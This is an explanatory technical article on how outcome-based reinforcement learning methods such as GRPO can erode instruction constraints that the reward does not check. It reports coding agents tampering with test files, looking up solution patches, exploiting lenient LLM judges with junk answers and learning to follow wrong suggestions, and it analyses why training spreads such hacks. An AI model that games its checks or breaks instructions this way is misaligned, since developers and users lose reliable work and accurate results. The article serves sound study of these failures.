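# How unrewarded constraints survive or erode in outcome-based reinforcement learning

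## Outcome rewards, rollouts and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For large language models, it is usually one of the last stages of training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate worked examples. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer or whether a program passes its tests. The steps the model took to reach that result do not affect the score.

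People who set tasks usually set limits too. A programmer may ask for a bug fix and forbid changes to the test files, or a company may let a model make at most ten paid requests to an outside service. If the training score has no term for such a limit, it doesn't directly encourage the model to respect the limit. But models normally enter this stage with some habit of following instructions, and hundreds or thousands of updates can preserve that habit, strengthen it, or replace it with violation. Which happens depends largely on parts of the training procedure simple enough to work through by hand.

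### A coding agent and its test files

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Its prompt might be to fix a bug without editing the test files. When the agent stops, a scoring program runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. An attempt, from the prompt to the agent's last action, is a *rollout*, and its score is the *outcome reward*.

Developers train current models in much this way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes agents that act in a sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user before a verifier scores the outcome. Rewards can also be fractional. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe a coding model from the software company JetBrains whose reward on some tasks was the fraction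 of tests passed. The logic is the same for rewards of 0 or 1, which are easier to follow.

A rollout either respects the limit or breaks it, and it either earns the reward or does not:

| | Tests pass (reward 1) | Tests fail (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Test files untouched | compliant success | compliant failure |
| Test files edited | violating success | violating failure |

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives real frequencies from an automated review of a Qwen-Turbo model's rollouts on software-repair tasks. The model tampered with tests in 3.69% of rollouts. Only 47.29% of those passed the final check, compared with 59.99% of all rollouts. These figures imply that about 58% of rollouts were compliant successes, 38% were compliant failures, and violating successes and violating failures made up a little under 2% each. The match to the running example is loose because the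 team classed tampering as a suspect shortcut, not as a breach of a particular instruction.

Three quantities describe such a mixture on a given prompt. The *violation probability* $p_v$ is the chance that a rollout breaks the constraint, $s_c$ is the share of compliant rollouts that earn the reward, and $s_v$ is the share of violating rollouts that do. The overall success rate is $(1-p_v)\,s_c + p_v\,s_v$. The Qwen figures correspond to a $p_v$ of 3.7%, an $s_v$ of 47% and an $s_c$ of about 60%, but they are averages over many tasks. An agent may well tamper more on tasks it is already failing, so the gap between $s_v$ and $s_c$ does not show that tampering lowers the chance of success on any one task.

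### One training step

At the start of a training step, the model samples $G$ separate attempts at the same prompt. These attempts form a *group*, and the scoring program gives each one a reward. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to probabilities that it computes. Training changes those probabilities.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a rollout, $R(y)$ for its reward, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for *policy*, the field's word for the model in its role as a chooser of actions. The aim is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$. The parameters enter this sum only through the probabilities, and calculus gives $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. So

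$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy-gradient formula. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ points in the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable, and the reward determines how much weight that vector gets. Since the right-hand side is an average over the model's own rollouts, a trainer can estimate it from a sample of them.

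The formula needs no mathematical description of the test suite or the operating system. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the log-probability of a rollout is a sum of terms for what the model wrote and terms for how the environment responded. The environment terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. This leaves a sum over the model's own tokens, and in the simplest form each token's term is multiplied by the same reward. Wolfe's explainer *REINFORCE*, named after the oldest algorithm of this kind, describes this as treating the entire response as a single action. If the agent edits a test file during a rollout that earns a reward of 1, the update raises the probability of the tokens that made the edit along with the tokens that fixed the bug.

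With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw formula only ever pushes up. Successes gain and failures contribute nothing. That is correct on average but very noisy, so trainers subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward, which gives $(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone as long as $b$ does not depend on which rollout came up:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

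The probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so subtracting the same baseline from every reward doesn't change the update on average. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

That leaves the choice of baseline. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI, normally uses a learned value function: a network that learns during training to predict the reward still to come from each point in a rollout. For a language model this network is typically another large model, with the memory bill to match. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced it with the average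 reward of the group. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and applies it to every token of the rollout.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the bug: four compliant successes, two compliant failures, one violating success and one violating failure. Five of the eight earn the reward, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each success gets an advantage of $0.375/0.484\approx+0.77$ and each failure gets $-0.625/0.484\approx-1.29$, whether or not the attempt violated the constraint.

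A group mean slightly violates the rule that a baseline should not depend on the rollout being scored, because it includes that rollout's reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this only multiplies every advantage by $(G-1)/G$ compared with a baseline that leaves that rollout out, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it changes how much weight training gives to easy and hard prompts.

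Bay and Yearick also derive a compact expression for the whole step. Let $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, and let $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_0$ be the averages of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the successes and over the failures. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update from that prompt is exactly

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar u_1-\bar u_0),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Each update moves the model toward the average successful rollout in a group and away from the average failed one. The step is largest when the group splits evenly between success and failure, and zero when all the rewards are equal. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group receive the same reward with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick put the average of this probability at 44% for groups of eight on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. The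 update has no term for compliance. Rollouts that violate the constraint can succeed or fail, and they affect what the model learns about the constraint only if they make up different shares of the successes and failures.

### Clipping and the reference policy

Sampling rollouts is expensive, so trainers often take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the model is no longer the one that produced the data, and Schulman and colleagues found that reusing data this way often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy starts from the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the model sampled it:

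$$\rho_{i,t}=\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid z_{i,t})\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid z_{i,t}),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of rollout $i$, $z_{i,t}$ is the prompt together with all the text before that token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the batch.

GRPO took over the same device. The objective that it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

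where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the rollout and $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearer endpoint. The last term is the KL penalty, a cost with weight $\beta$ for giving outputs probabilities that differ from those of a frozen earlier copy of the model, the *reference policy*.

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it contributes a gradient that raises this probability if the rollout's advantage is positive, but contributes none once the probability exceeds 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the gradient lowers the probability and disappears below 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, a token whose probability has moved in the direction opposite to the one the advantage favors still receives its full gradient. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 the best result,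 Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

Clipping only weakly limits how far a token's probability can move. It removes the incentive to go past the limit, but tokens share the model's parameters, so gradients from other tokens can still push the probability further. The limit also resets with each batch, so ten batches in a row that each moved the token to the limit would raise its probability from 0.10 to about 0.62. If the trainer takes only one gradient step per batch, as Shao and colleagues did, the ratio is 1 when the step is computed, and clipping should have no effect.

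### What developers use in 2026

GRPO and its close relatives are now the usual choice for this kind of training. Bay and Yearick call GRPO the workhorse of the field, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found it was the dominant algorithm among the reasoning models it examined, though at least one used PPO.

The settings have changed since 2024. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question and used a KL weight of 0.04. Kojic and colleagues sampled 16 for each of 256 prompts per step, skipped the division by the standard deviation, discarded groups in which every rollout received the same reward, and set the KL weight to zero. Their clipping interval was asymmetric, from 0.8 to 1.28, so a single batch can raise the probability of tokens in an above-average rollout more than it can lower the probability of tokens in a below-average one. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains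 an agent to judge code, uses the same group size, clipping interval and KL weight.

Kojic and colleagues write that recent large open systems have converged on leaving out the KL term, and Lambert reports that many reasoning setups switch it off. *The Imitation Game* (2026), on training models to reason through code, still used one, with a weight of 0.001 and groups of eight rollouts. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models with its own objective instead of GRPO. K2's version uses a mean reward as its baseline, so, as in GRPO, a rollout becomes more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the average.

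### What makes a constraint unrewarded

Let $o(y)$ be the result that the scoring program checks for rollout $y$, which in the running example is whether the tests pass. Let $c(y)$ be 1 if the rollout breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. The constraint is *unrewarded* if the reward depends only on the result, $R(y)=f(o(y))$. Two rollouts with the same result then get the same reward, even if only one of them breaks the constraint.

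Under this definition, breaking the constraint can still change the average reward, but only by changing the result. For example, editing the test files may make a pass more or less likely, in which case $s_v$ and $s_c$ differ.

If the scoring program also compared the test files with the originals and returned 0 for any change, the same instruction would be a rewarded constraint, and training would directly discourage violations. Many instructions are rewarded constraints. About a fifth of the training prompts that Kojic and colleagues used were for instruction following, including format rules that a program can check, such as a required data structure.

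In the same project, JetBrains wanted one version of Mellum 2 to answer briefly, without reasoning aloud. In an early run the reward had no term for this, and the model began to fill its answers with second thoughts. The team then added this constraint to the reward by penalizing correct answers according to how many words like "wait" and "hmm" they contained. Near the end of training, the average mathematics rollout had 7.3 such words in the run without the penalty and 0.6 in the run with it. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the words it counted, but weaker evidence that it reduced reasoning aloud in general, which a model could do in other words.

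An unrewarded constraint is also different from a flaw in the reward, although one action can involve both. Suppose the agent deletes the failing test, the scoring program runs the remaining tests, and the rollout earns a 1 with the bug still in place. The Qwen Team calls this a false positive, or reward hacking when an agent actively exploits such a flaw. A developer can fix this flaw by running a clean copy of the original tests. But the instruction not to edit test files remains unrewarded, because an agent that fixes the bug and also edits those files still earns a 1. Conversely, an agent can exploit the reward without touching a test file, by writing code that only returns the expected answers for the visible tests.

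A rollout that succeeds while violating a constraint may still contain good work. An agent limited to ten paid requests may find the right answer with the eleventh. In the Qwen Team's review, 4.32% of rollouts retrieved solution material, such as the patch from the original repair, and 72.34% of those passed, compared with 59.99% of rollouts overall. The team counts this as reward hacking because the agent did not solve the problem itself. That is the right description for someone who wants to train a skilled debugger. A user who only wanted working software might see nothing wrong with the patch, but might still object to how the agent got it if the instructions had ruled out looking the answer up.

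## When training tests a constraint at all

The argument that outcome-based training erodes unrewarded constraints has four premises:

1. Some of the model's rollouts violate the constraint.
2. On the same prompt, violating rollouts earn more reward on average than compliant ones.
3. An update that favors those violating rollouts also makes violations more likely in later rollouts.
4. Nothing else in training, such as the KL penalty, pulls the model back hard enough.

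An agent that usually fails to fix a bug, but sometimes edits the failing test and earns the reward, satisfies the first two conditions. If the other two also hold, the agent will edit tests more and more often.

The premise that violations earn more is about the rollouts a model actually produces, not all the rollouts that are possible. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) constructs tasks that have a compliant solution but where earning the highest reward requires breaking the limits. A model may never find that best shortcut, and the violations it does find may score worse than its compliant work. When rewards are only 0 or 1 and a compliant rollout can earn a 1, no violation can score higher, but violations may still earn more on average by succeeding more often.

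Training tests a constraint only if some rollouts violate it. A short calculation shows why, and how strongly the reward affects compliance when some do.

### The covariance between reward and compliance

Imagine a dial that makes the model more compliant on one prompt and changes nothing else. Let $k(y)=1-c(y)$, which is 1 for a compliant rollout and 0 for a violating one, and let $\lambda$ be the setting of the dial:

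$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda k(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,e^{\lambda k(y')}}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the original model. A positive $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of compliance by $e^\lambda$ but does not change the relative probabilities of any two compliant rollouts or of any two violating ones.

At $\lambda=0$, the derivative of $\log\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)$ is $k(y)-\mathbb{E}[k]$. The policy-gradient formula then gives the rate at which expected reward changes as the dial starts to turn:

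$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}[R]\Big|_{\lambda=0}=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,(k-\mathbb{E}[k])\big]=\mathrm{Cov}(R,k).$$

The share of compliant rollouts is $\mathbb{E}[k]=1-p_v$, and the share of compliant successes is $\mathbb{E}[Rk]=(1-p_v)s_c$. Substituting these, along with the earlier expression for the overall success rate $\mathbb{E}[R]$, gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,k)=p_v(1-p_v)(s_c-s_v).$$

A positive value means reward favors compliance on this prompt, and a negative value means it favors violation. The value is zero if every rollout complies, every rollout violates, or both kinds succeed equally often. The factor $p_v(1-p_v)$ peaks at 0.25, when half the rollouts violate. At $p_v=0.01$ it is 0.0099, so the same gap in success rates has about a twenty-fifth of the effect it has at the peak.

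In the earlier group of eight attempts, two violated the constraint and one of those succeeded, while four of the six compliant attempts succeeded. The covariance between compliance and reward is $0.25\times0.75\times(0.667-0.5)\approx0.031$. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.484, which gives about 0.065. The result is still positive, so training on this group makes the agent slightly more likely to leave the tests alone.

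Evolutionary biologists use the same relation. In *The Price equation program* (2018), the change that natural selection makes to the average of a characteristic is the covariance between that characteristic and fitness, including when the characteristic is coded 0 or 1. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, carried this over to language models. Let $\omega(y\mid x)$ be a rollout's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new average of $k$ is $\mathbb{E}[\omega k]$ under the old model, and $\omega$ itself averages 1, so

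$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\omega k]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,k).$$

This holds exactly for any update, because $\omega$ includes the effects of sampling noise, clipping and everything else that moved the probabilities. But nobody can compute $\omega$ before making the update. The covariance with reward is less complete but more useful for prediction, since it needs only the current model's behaviour and scores. The two agree, up to a constant, if the update changes each rollout's probability in proportion to its advantage.

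Soubki and colleagues first checked their formula on a simulated policy, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Reward depended on each answer's hidden quality, and the trait they tracked was only correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, but it could do neither if no answer had it.

They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs at each setting ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one of three did. The summed covariances matched the measured change to within 0.016. Since the formula is an algebraic identity, this match mainly shows that sampling can estimate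 it well. The more informative result is that rewarding only correct answers could train a model to follow almost every wrong suggestion.

### Why the comparison must stay within a prompt

Suppose an agent trains equally often on two bugs, with these rates:

| | Violation probability | Compliant rollouts that succeed | Violating rollouts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 2% | 90% | 95% |
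| Hard bug | 40% | 10% | 20% |

On each bug, violating rollouts succeed more often than compliant ones, so training pushes toward violation on both. Pooling the two bugs reverses the comparison, with 60% of compliant rollouts succeeding and only 24% of violating ones, because most violations happen on the hard bug, where most attempts fail anyway. Someone reading only the pooled logs would wrongly conclude that training favors compliance.

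Training changes how likely each rollout is given a prompt, but not which prompts the trainer supplies. The probabilities of all rollouts for a prompt add up to 1 before and after an update, so $\omega$ averages exactly 1 within every prompt, and differences between prompts drop out of the covariance. A baseline doesn't change the average update, so this also holds without one.

To find out whether training pushed toward or away from the constraint, a developer should compare violating and compliant rollouts within each group, then average the differences, weighting each group according to how it enters the update.

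### How often a violation turns up

If rollouts are independent, a group of $G$ contains at least one violation with probability $1-(1-p_v)^G$. The table applies this formula to groups of 16 and to a run of 102,400 rollouts, assuming $p_v$ is the same on every prompt and does not change during training. With the batch size that Kojic and colleagues used, 102,400 rollouts is only 25 training steps.

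| Violation probability | Chance of a violation in a group of 16 | Expected violations in 102,400 rollouts | Chance of at least one in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 1,024 | nearly 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 102 | nearly 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.016% | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A violation that an evaluator would be unlikely to see in a thousand test rollouts can easily appear during training. When violations are this rare, nearly every one is the only violation in its group. The number that occur in training therefore depends on the total number of rollouts and hardly at all on how the trainer groups them.

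Larger groups do add to that total if the number of prompts stays the same. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using between 16 and 64 rollouts per prompt. With more rollouts per prompt, training could reach the point where half of all rollouts exploited a loophole in fewer steps. They attribute this to a better chance of finding exploits that are rare at first. But runs with a higher starting rate of exploitation did not always reach that point earlier, so $p_v$ at the start of training is a poor predictor of the timing.

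The most direct test of whether violations must appear before training can reinforce them is *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026). They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using a second language model to judge its answers. Some judges accepted junk such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known junk patterns. In one run of 76,800 rollouts against a judge known to be exploitable, five junk answers appeared and none of the patterns became dominant.

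Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on data that included the junk patterns, so that it produced them more often, and repeated the reinforcement learning. With one especially vulnerable judge, a pattern took over in all three runs that started from these models and in none of the three that started from a matched model without the junk. This is good causal evidence that the starting frequency matters. Across their main experiments, each pattern that took hold had first appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses, which suggests that one sampled violation is usually far from enough, at least for a model of this size over 300 steps.

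In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect secretly rewarded a small Llama model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The share of stories containing the word rose from 0.16% at the start to 47.7% by step 100. The researchers concluded that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. That is right in principle for a run of unlimited length, since any positive probability eventually yields a sample. But 0.16% is about 25 times the rate in the run where Lyu and colleagues saw five junk answers and no takeover. With 128 rollouts per step, "Tuesday" would appear roughly every five steps from the outset. The word also earned reward directly, so the experiment guaranteed that rollouts containing it would tend to score higher.

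Results from a related Prime Intellect experiment fit the factor $p_v(1-p_v)$ well. The variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked when 34% to 58% of rollouts contained the rewarded word, and fell back toward zero once nearly all of them did.

A developer could try to check before training that $p_v$ is low enough. *Reward hacking indicators*, from the open AI research group EleutherAI, proposes roughly this test. If the expected number of exploits over the whole run is far below one, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that exploits its reward. But a low $p_v$ is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.00001, a developer needs about 300,000 rollouts without a single violation, and even then a training run of 102,400 rollouts could easily contain one.

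EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would write rare exploits by starting it off with snippets of exploit-related reasoning and correcting for how unlikely those snippets were. At the first checkpoint, ordinary sampling found two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, while the corrected estimate was three in a billion. Most of the early exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, and the snippets didn't cover those cases. Looking for deliberate violations can therefore badly undercount accidental ones. This should also be true in reinforcement learning, although the model in this study learned from worked examples rather than rewards.

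EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit flawed coding tests very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers suspected that what these models learned on one problem did not carry over well to others. If so, learning was slow at least partly because of this poor transfer, and not only because exploits rarely appeared.

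### Groups in which every rollout earns the same reward

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group about constraint violations, however many it contains. Equal rewards are common on hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured the share of prompts that earned no reward before and after one pass of GRPO through the training data. Its training runs used eight rollouts per prompt.

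| Model | Problem set | Zero-reward prompts before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

These figures leave out groups in which every rollout succeeds, which can be the larger share. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) examined groups of eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at each of 3,000 mathematics problems. The model solved 56.8% of the problems on all eight attempts and 17.4% on none. With a reward for correctness alone, about 74% of the groups would have produced no reward-driven update.

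Trainers can avoid some of this waste. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaC-GRPO*, trained models on Sudoku puzzles of increasing difficulty. When training reached the hardest puzzles, 99.7% of groups had no variation in the reward for correct solutions under DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards such groups after sampling them. Only 54.7% had none under their own method, which waits until the model succeeds often enough before moving to harder puzzles. Such choices also determine which prompts can influence compliance. A constraint that matters only on very hard tasks may be tested regularly or almost never, depending on the schedule.

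The problem also affects methods that don't use groups. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size, so $|\mathrm{Cov}(R,k)|$ must be small wherever reward barely varies. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a broader result that covers every direction in parameter space. For one prompt, the length of the expected-reward gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power $2/3$. The constant depends on the output length and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. They proved a corresponding result for PPO. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a prompt the model nearly always fails can give as weak a signal as one it has mastered. GRPO enlarges small signals by dividing by the standard deviation, but it still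 gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all equal.

If rollouts that comply with an unrewarded constraint always succeed ($s_c=1$), violations cannot earn more reward, but if compliant rollouts always fail ($s_c=0$), any successful violation earns more. Suppose $s_c=0$, $s_v=0.5$ and $p_v=0.01$. About 7.7% of 16-rollout groups then contain a successful violation, and only violating rollouts in those groups have positive advantages. The other 92.3% of groups receive no reward and produce no reward-driven update. So a large share of zero-reward prompts, like the shares that Agrawal and colleagues found, does not mean that constraints on those prompts are safe, because the first successful rollouts may be violations.

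### Three limiting cases

An agent that always leaves the tests alone and always fails keeps complying because there are no violating rollouts whose rewards can be compared with those of its compliant ones. This protection is fragile because a language model ordinarily gives every token some probability, however small, and "always" means only that no violation has appeared yet. The agent's record looks the same whether its violation probability is one in ten thousand or one in ten billion, but a run of a million rollouts is likely to include a violation only at the higher probability.

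Outcome-based training also cannot directly restore compliance in an agent that always violates the constraint, even when compliance would earn more reward. Suppose the agent makes at least eleven paid requests on every task, although ten would work better. Then $s_c>s_v$, but $p_v(1-p_v)=0$, because the agent never produces a compliant rollout that training could reward. Someone would have to reintroduce compliant rollouts, for example by fine-tuning the agent on worked examples.

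Many constraints forbid things the model has no reason to do. Deleting a project's license file rarely helps fix a bug, so a model told not to delete it will very rarely do so, and attempts that violate the instruction will succeed about as often as those that comply. Near-perfect compliance with that instruction after training is weak evidence that the model will follow an instruction that makes reward harder to get.

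In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, wrong suggestions had almost no influence on models trained without suggestions or on models trained with suggestions that were right only 10% of the time. Training gave only the second group a reason to ignore suggestions, because the first group never saw any during training. The final measurement alone therefore doesn't show whether a model had such a reason.

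Every prompt shares the same parameters, so an update from one prompt can and does change compliance on others, including those where all rollouts complied or all rewards were equal. Deng and colleagues built such spillovers into their simulator. The covariance between $\omega$ and compliance still gives the exact change, because $\omega$ records every shift in probability whatever its cause. But we can't infer that compliance on a prompt stayed the same just because the reward did not test the constraint there. On such a prompt, the difference between $s_c$ and $s_v$ no longer determines the direction of change, and only measurement can establish it.

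A spillover can also lead training to test a constraint on prompts whose own rewards could not have started the test. If it raises the probability of a violation on a set of prompts from one in a million to one in ten thousand, almost every rollout will still comply, but the expected number of violations in 102,400 rollouts will rise from about 0.1 to about 10. Any violations that succeed where compliant attempts fail will then have positive advantages of their own.

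## Constraints that make no difference to the reward

Suppose a coding agent is told to leave a project's changelog alone while it fixes a bug. Obeying doesn't affect whether the tests pass, so $s_c=s_v$ and the covariance between reward and compliance is zero. Training can still change how often the agent complies, because the covariance describes an idealized update that changes compliance and nothing else. Real updates change many things at once, rely on small random samples, and use additional techniques such as clipping.

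### Lock-in

The research group Geodesic published a toy model in 2026 that shows one way a neutral habit can move. The policy in this model chooses among a few actions. Each action $i$ has a reward $r_i$ and an adjustable score $\theta_i$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Let $\bar r=\sum_j\pi_j r_j$ be the average reward. Raising one score makes that action more probable and shrinks all the others in proportion, so the derivative is

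$$\frac{\partial\bar r}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The update to an action's score is its probability times its advantage. Suppose the agent can fix the bug and leave the changelog alone (action $c$), fix the bug and edit the changelog (action $v$), or fail. Both fixes earn 1 and failure earns 0. The two fixes have the same advantage, $1-\bar r$, but the more common one gets the larger update because the model samples it more often. This is *lock-in*, in which the most common of several equally rewarded behaviours becomes even more common.

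The proof is short. The denominators cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, so $\log(\pi_c/\pi_v)=\theta_c-\theta_v$, and under continuous training

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_v}=(\pi_c-\pi_v)(1-\bar r).$$

As long as the agent sometimes fails, $1-\bar r$ is positive. If $c$ starts out more likely than $v$, the right-hand side is positive and the gap between their scores grows. The gap can't later close, because it grows whenever it is positive, so the ratio strictly increases. Geodesic credits the first proof to Barzdukas and colleagues, who proved the result for mixtures of fixed policies in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026).

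We can calculate how much the ratio grows in this model because two quantities stay constant. These are the sum of the three scores and the difference $e^{-\theta_v}-e^{-\theta_c}$, whose two terms fall at the same rate. For example, suppose the agent starts with a 12% chance of a compliant fix, an 8% chance of a violating fix and an 80% chance of failure.

| Overall success rate | Compliant share of successes |
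|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 60% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 89% |

If the starting chances were swapped, violations would make up 77% and then 89% of successes. The shift then slows because few failures remain to compare the successes against. Late in training, quadrupling the number of steps only about doubles the ratio.

### How chance picks the winner

Geodesic then simulated training from sampled groups with a method called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which matches GRPO without the division by the standard deviation when the trainer takes one gradient step per batch. If action $i$ appears $n_i$ times in a group of $G$, its score changes by

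$$\Delta\theta_i=\eta\,\frac{n_i}{G}\,(r_i-\hat r),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat r$ is the group's mean reward. The exact probability has become an observed share.

Geodesic started twenty simulated runs with the two best actions exactly tied. Under the exact gradient they would stay tied, but in the sampled runs one action often pulled ahead. The runs ended further apart when groups were small and the learning rate was high.

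Suppose each of the two kinds of fix has a 10% chance of being sampled. About 53% of groups of eight then contain exactly one of the two kinds, and only that kind has its score raised. In a group of 256, each kind appears 25.6 times on average, give or take about 5, so the two get similar updates. A lower learning rate also reduces the effect of chance. Each step adds noise to the gap between the scores, with variance proportional to $\eta^2/G$, and the same amount of learning takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$. The total variance is therefore proportional to $\eta/G$, so halving the learning rate reduces it about as much as doubling the group size. Lock-in then amplifies any lead that arises by chance.

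*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a closely related result for sampled groups. The result applies to tasks with two separate scores, where some rollouts earn only the first and others only the second. On average, the update favors whichever of these two outcomes is more likely, and neither if they are equally likely. This holds for GRPO's advantages with or without division by the standard deviation, so lock-in does not depend on Geodesic's choice of algorithm.

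Real trainers also average over many prompts at each step. If a habit works the same way on all of them, the effective sample size is probably closer to the whole batch than to one group. With thousands of rollouts per step, chance should matter much less than it does in Geodesic's small-group simulations, unless the habit comes up on only a few prompts.

### A hack that pays slightly more

Geodesic also tested what happens when the rewards for the two actions are not quite equal. It imagined a model that can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully and a hack that always earns the reward without doing the task. Faithful work earns an average reward of 0.8, the hack earns 1.0 and failure earns 0.

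Early in training the average reward is close to zero, so the faithful score rises at a rate of about $0.8\,\pi_F$ and the hacking score at about $\pi_H$. The faithful score therefore rises faster if faithful work starts out more than 1.25 times as likely as the hack. When the two started out equally likely, the simulated policy learned to hack. When Geodesic made the hack rarer at the start, the policy learned faithful work first.

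That did not last, because as the average reward approaches 0.8, faithful work stops being better than average, while the hack still beats the average by 0.2. When faithful work dominates and the hack has a small probability $h$, $h$ grows at a rate of about $0.4h^2$, so the hack takes over after about $2.5/h$, measured in learning rate times steps. A hack at 0.1% takes about ten times as long as one at 1%. Under the exact gradient, the policy always converges to the highest-reward action, so a good start only delays the hack. An agent that behaves well at the end of a run may just not have trained long enough for the hack to take over.

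Sampling makes a good starting point less reliable. A few sampled runs happened to hit the hack early and learned it, even though they began from starting points that stayed safe throughout the exact-gradient run.

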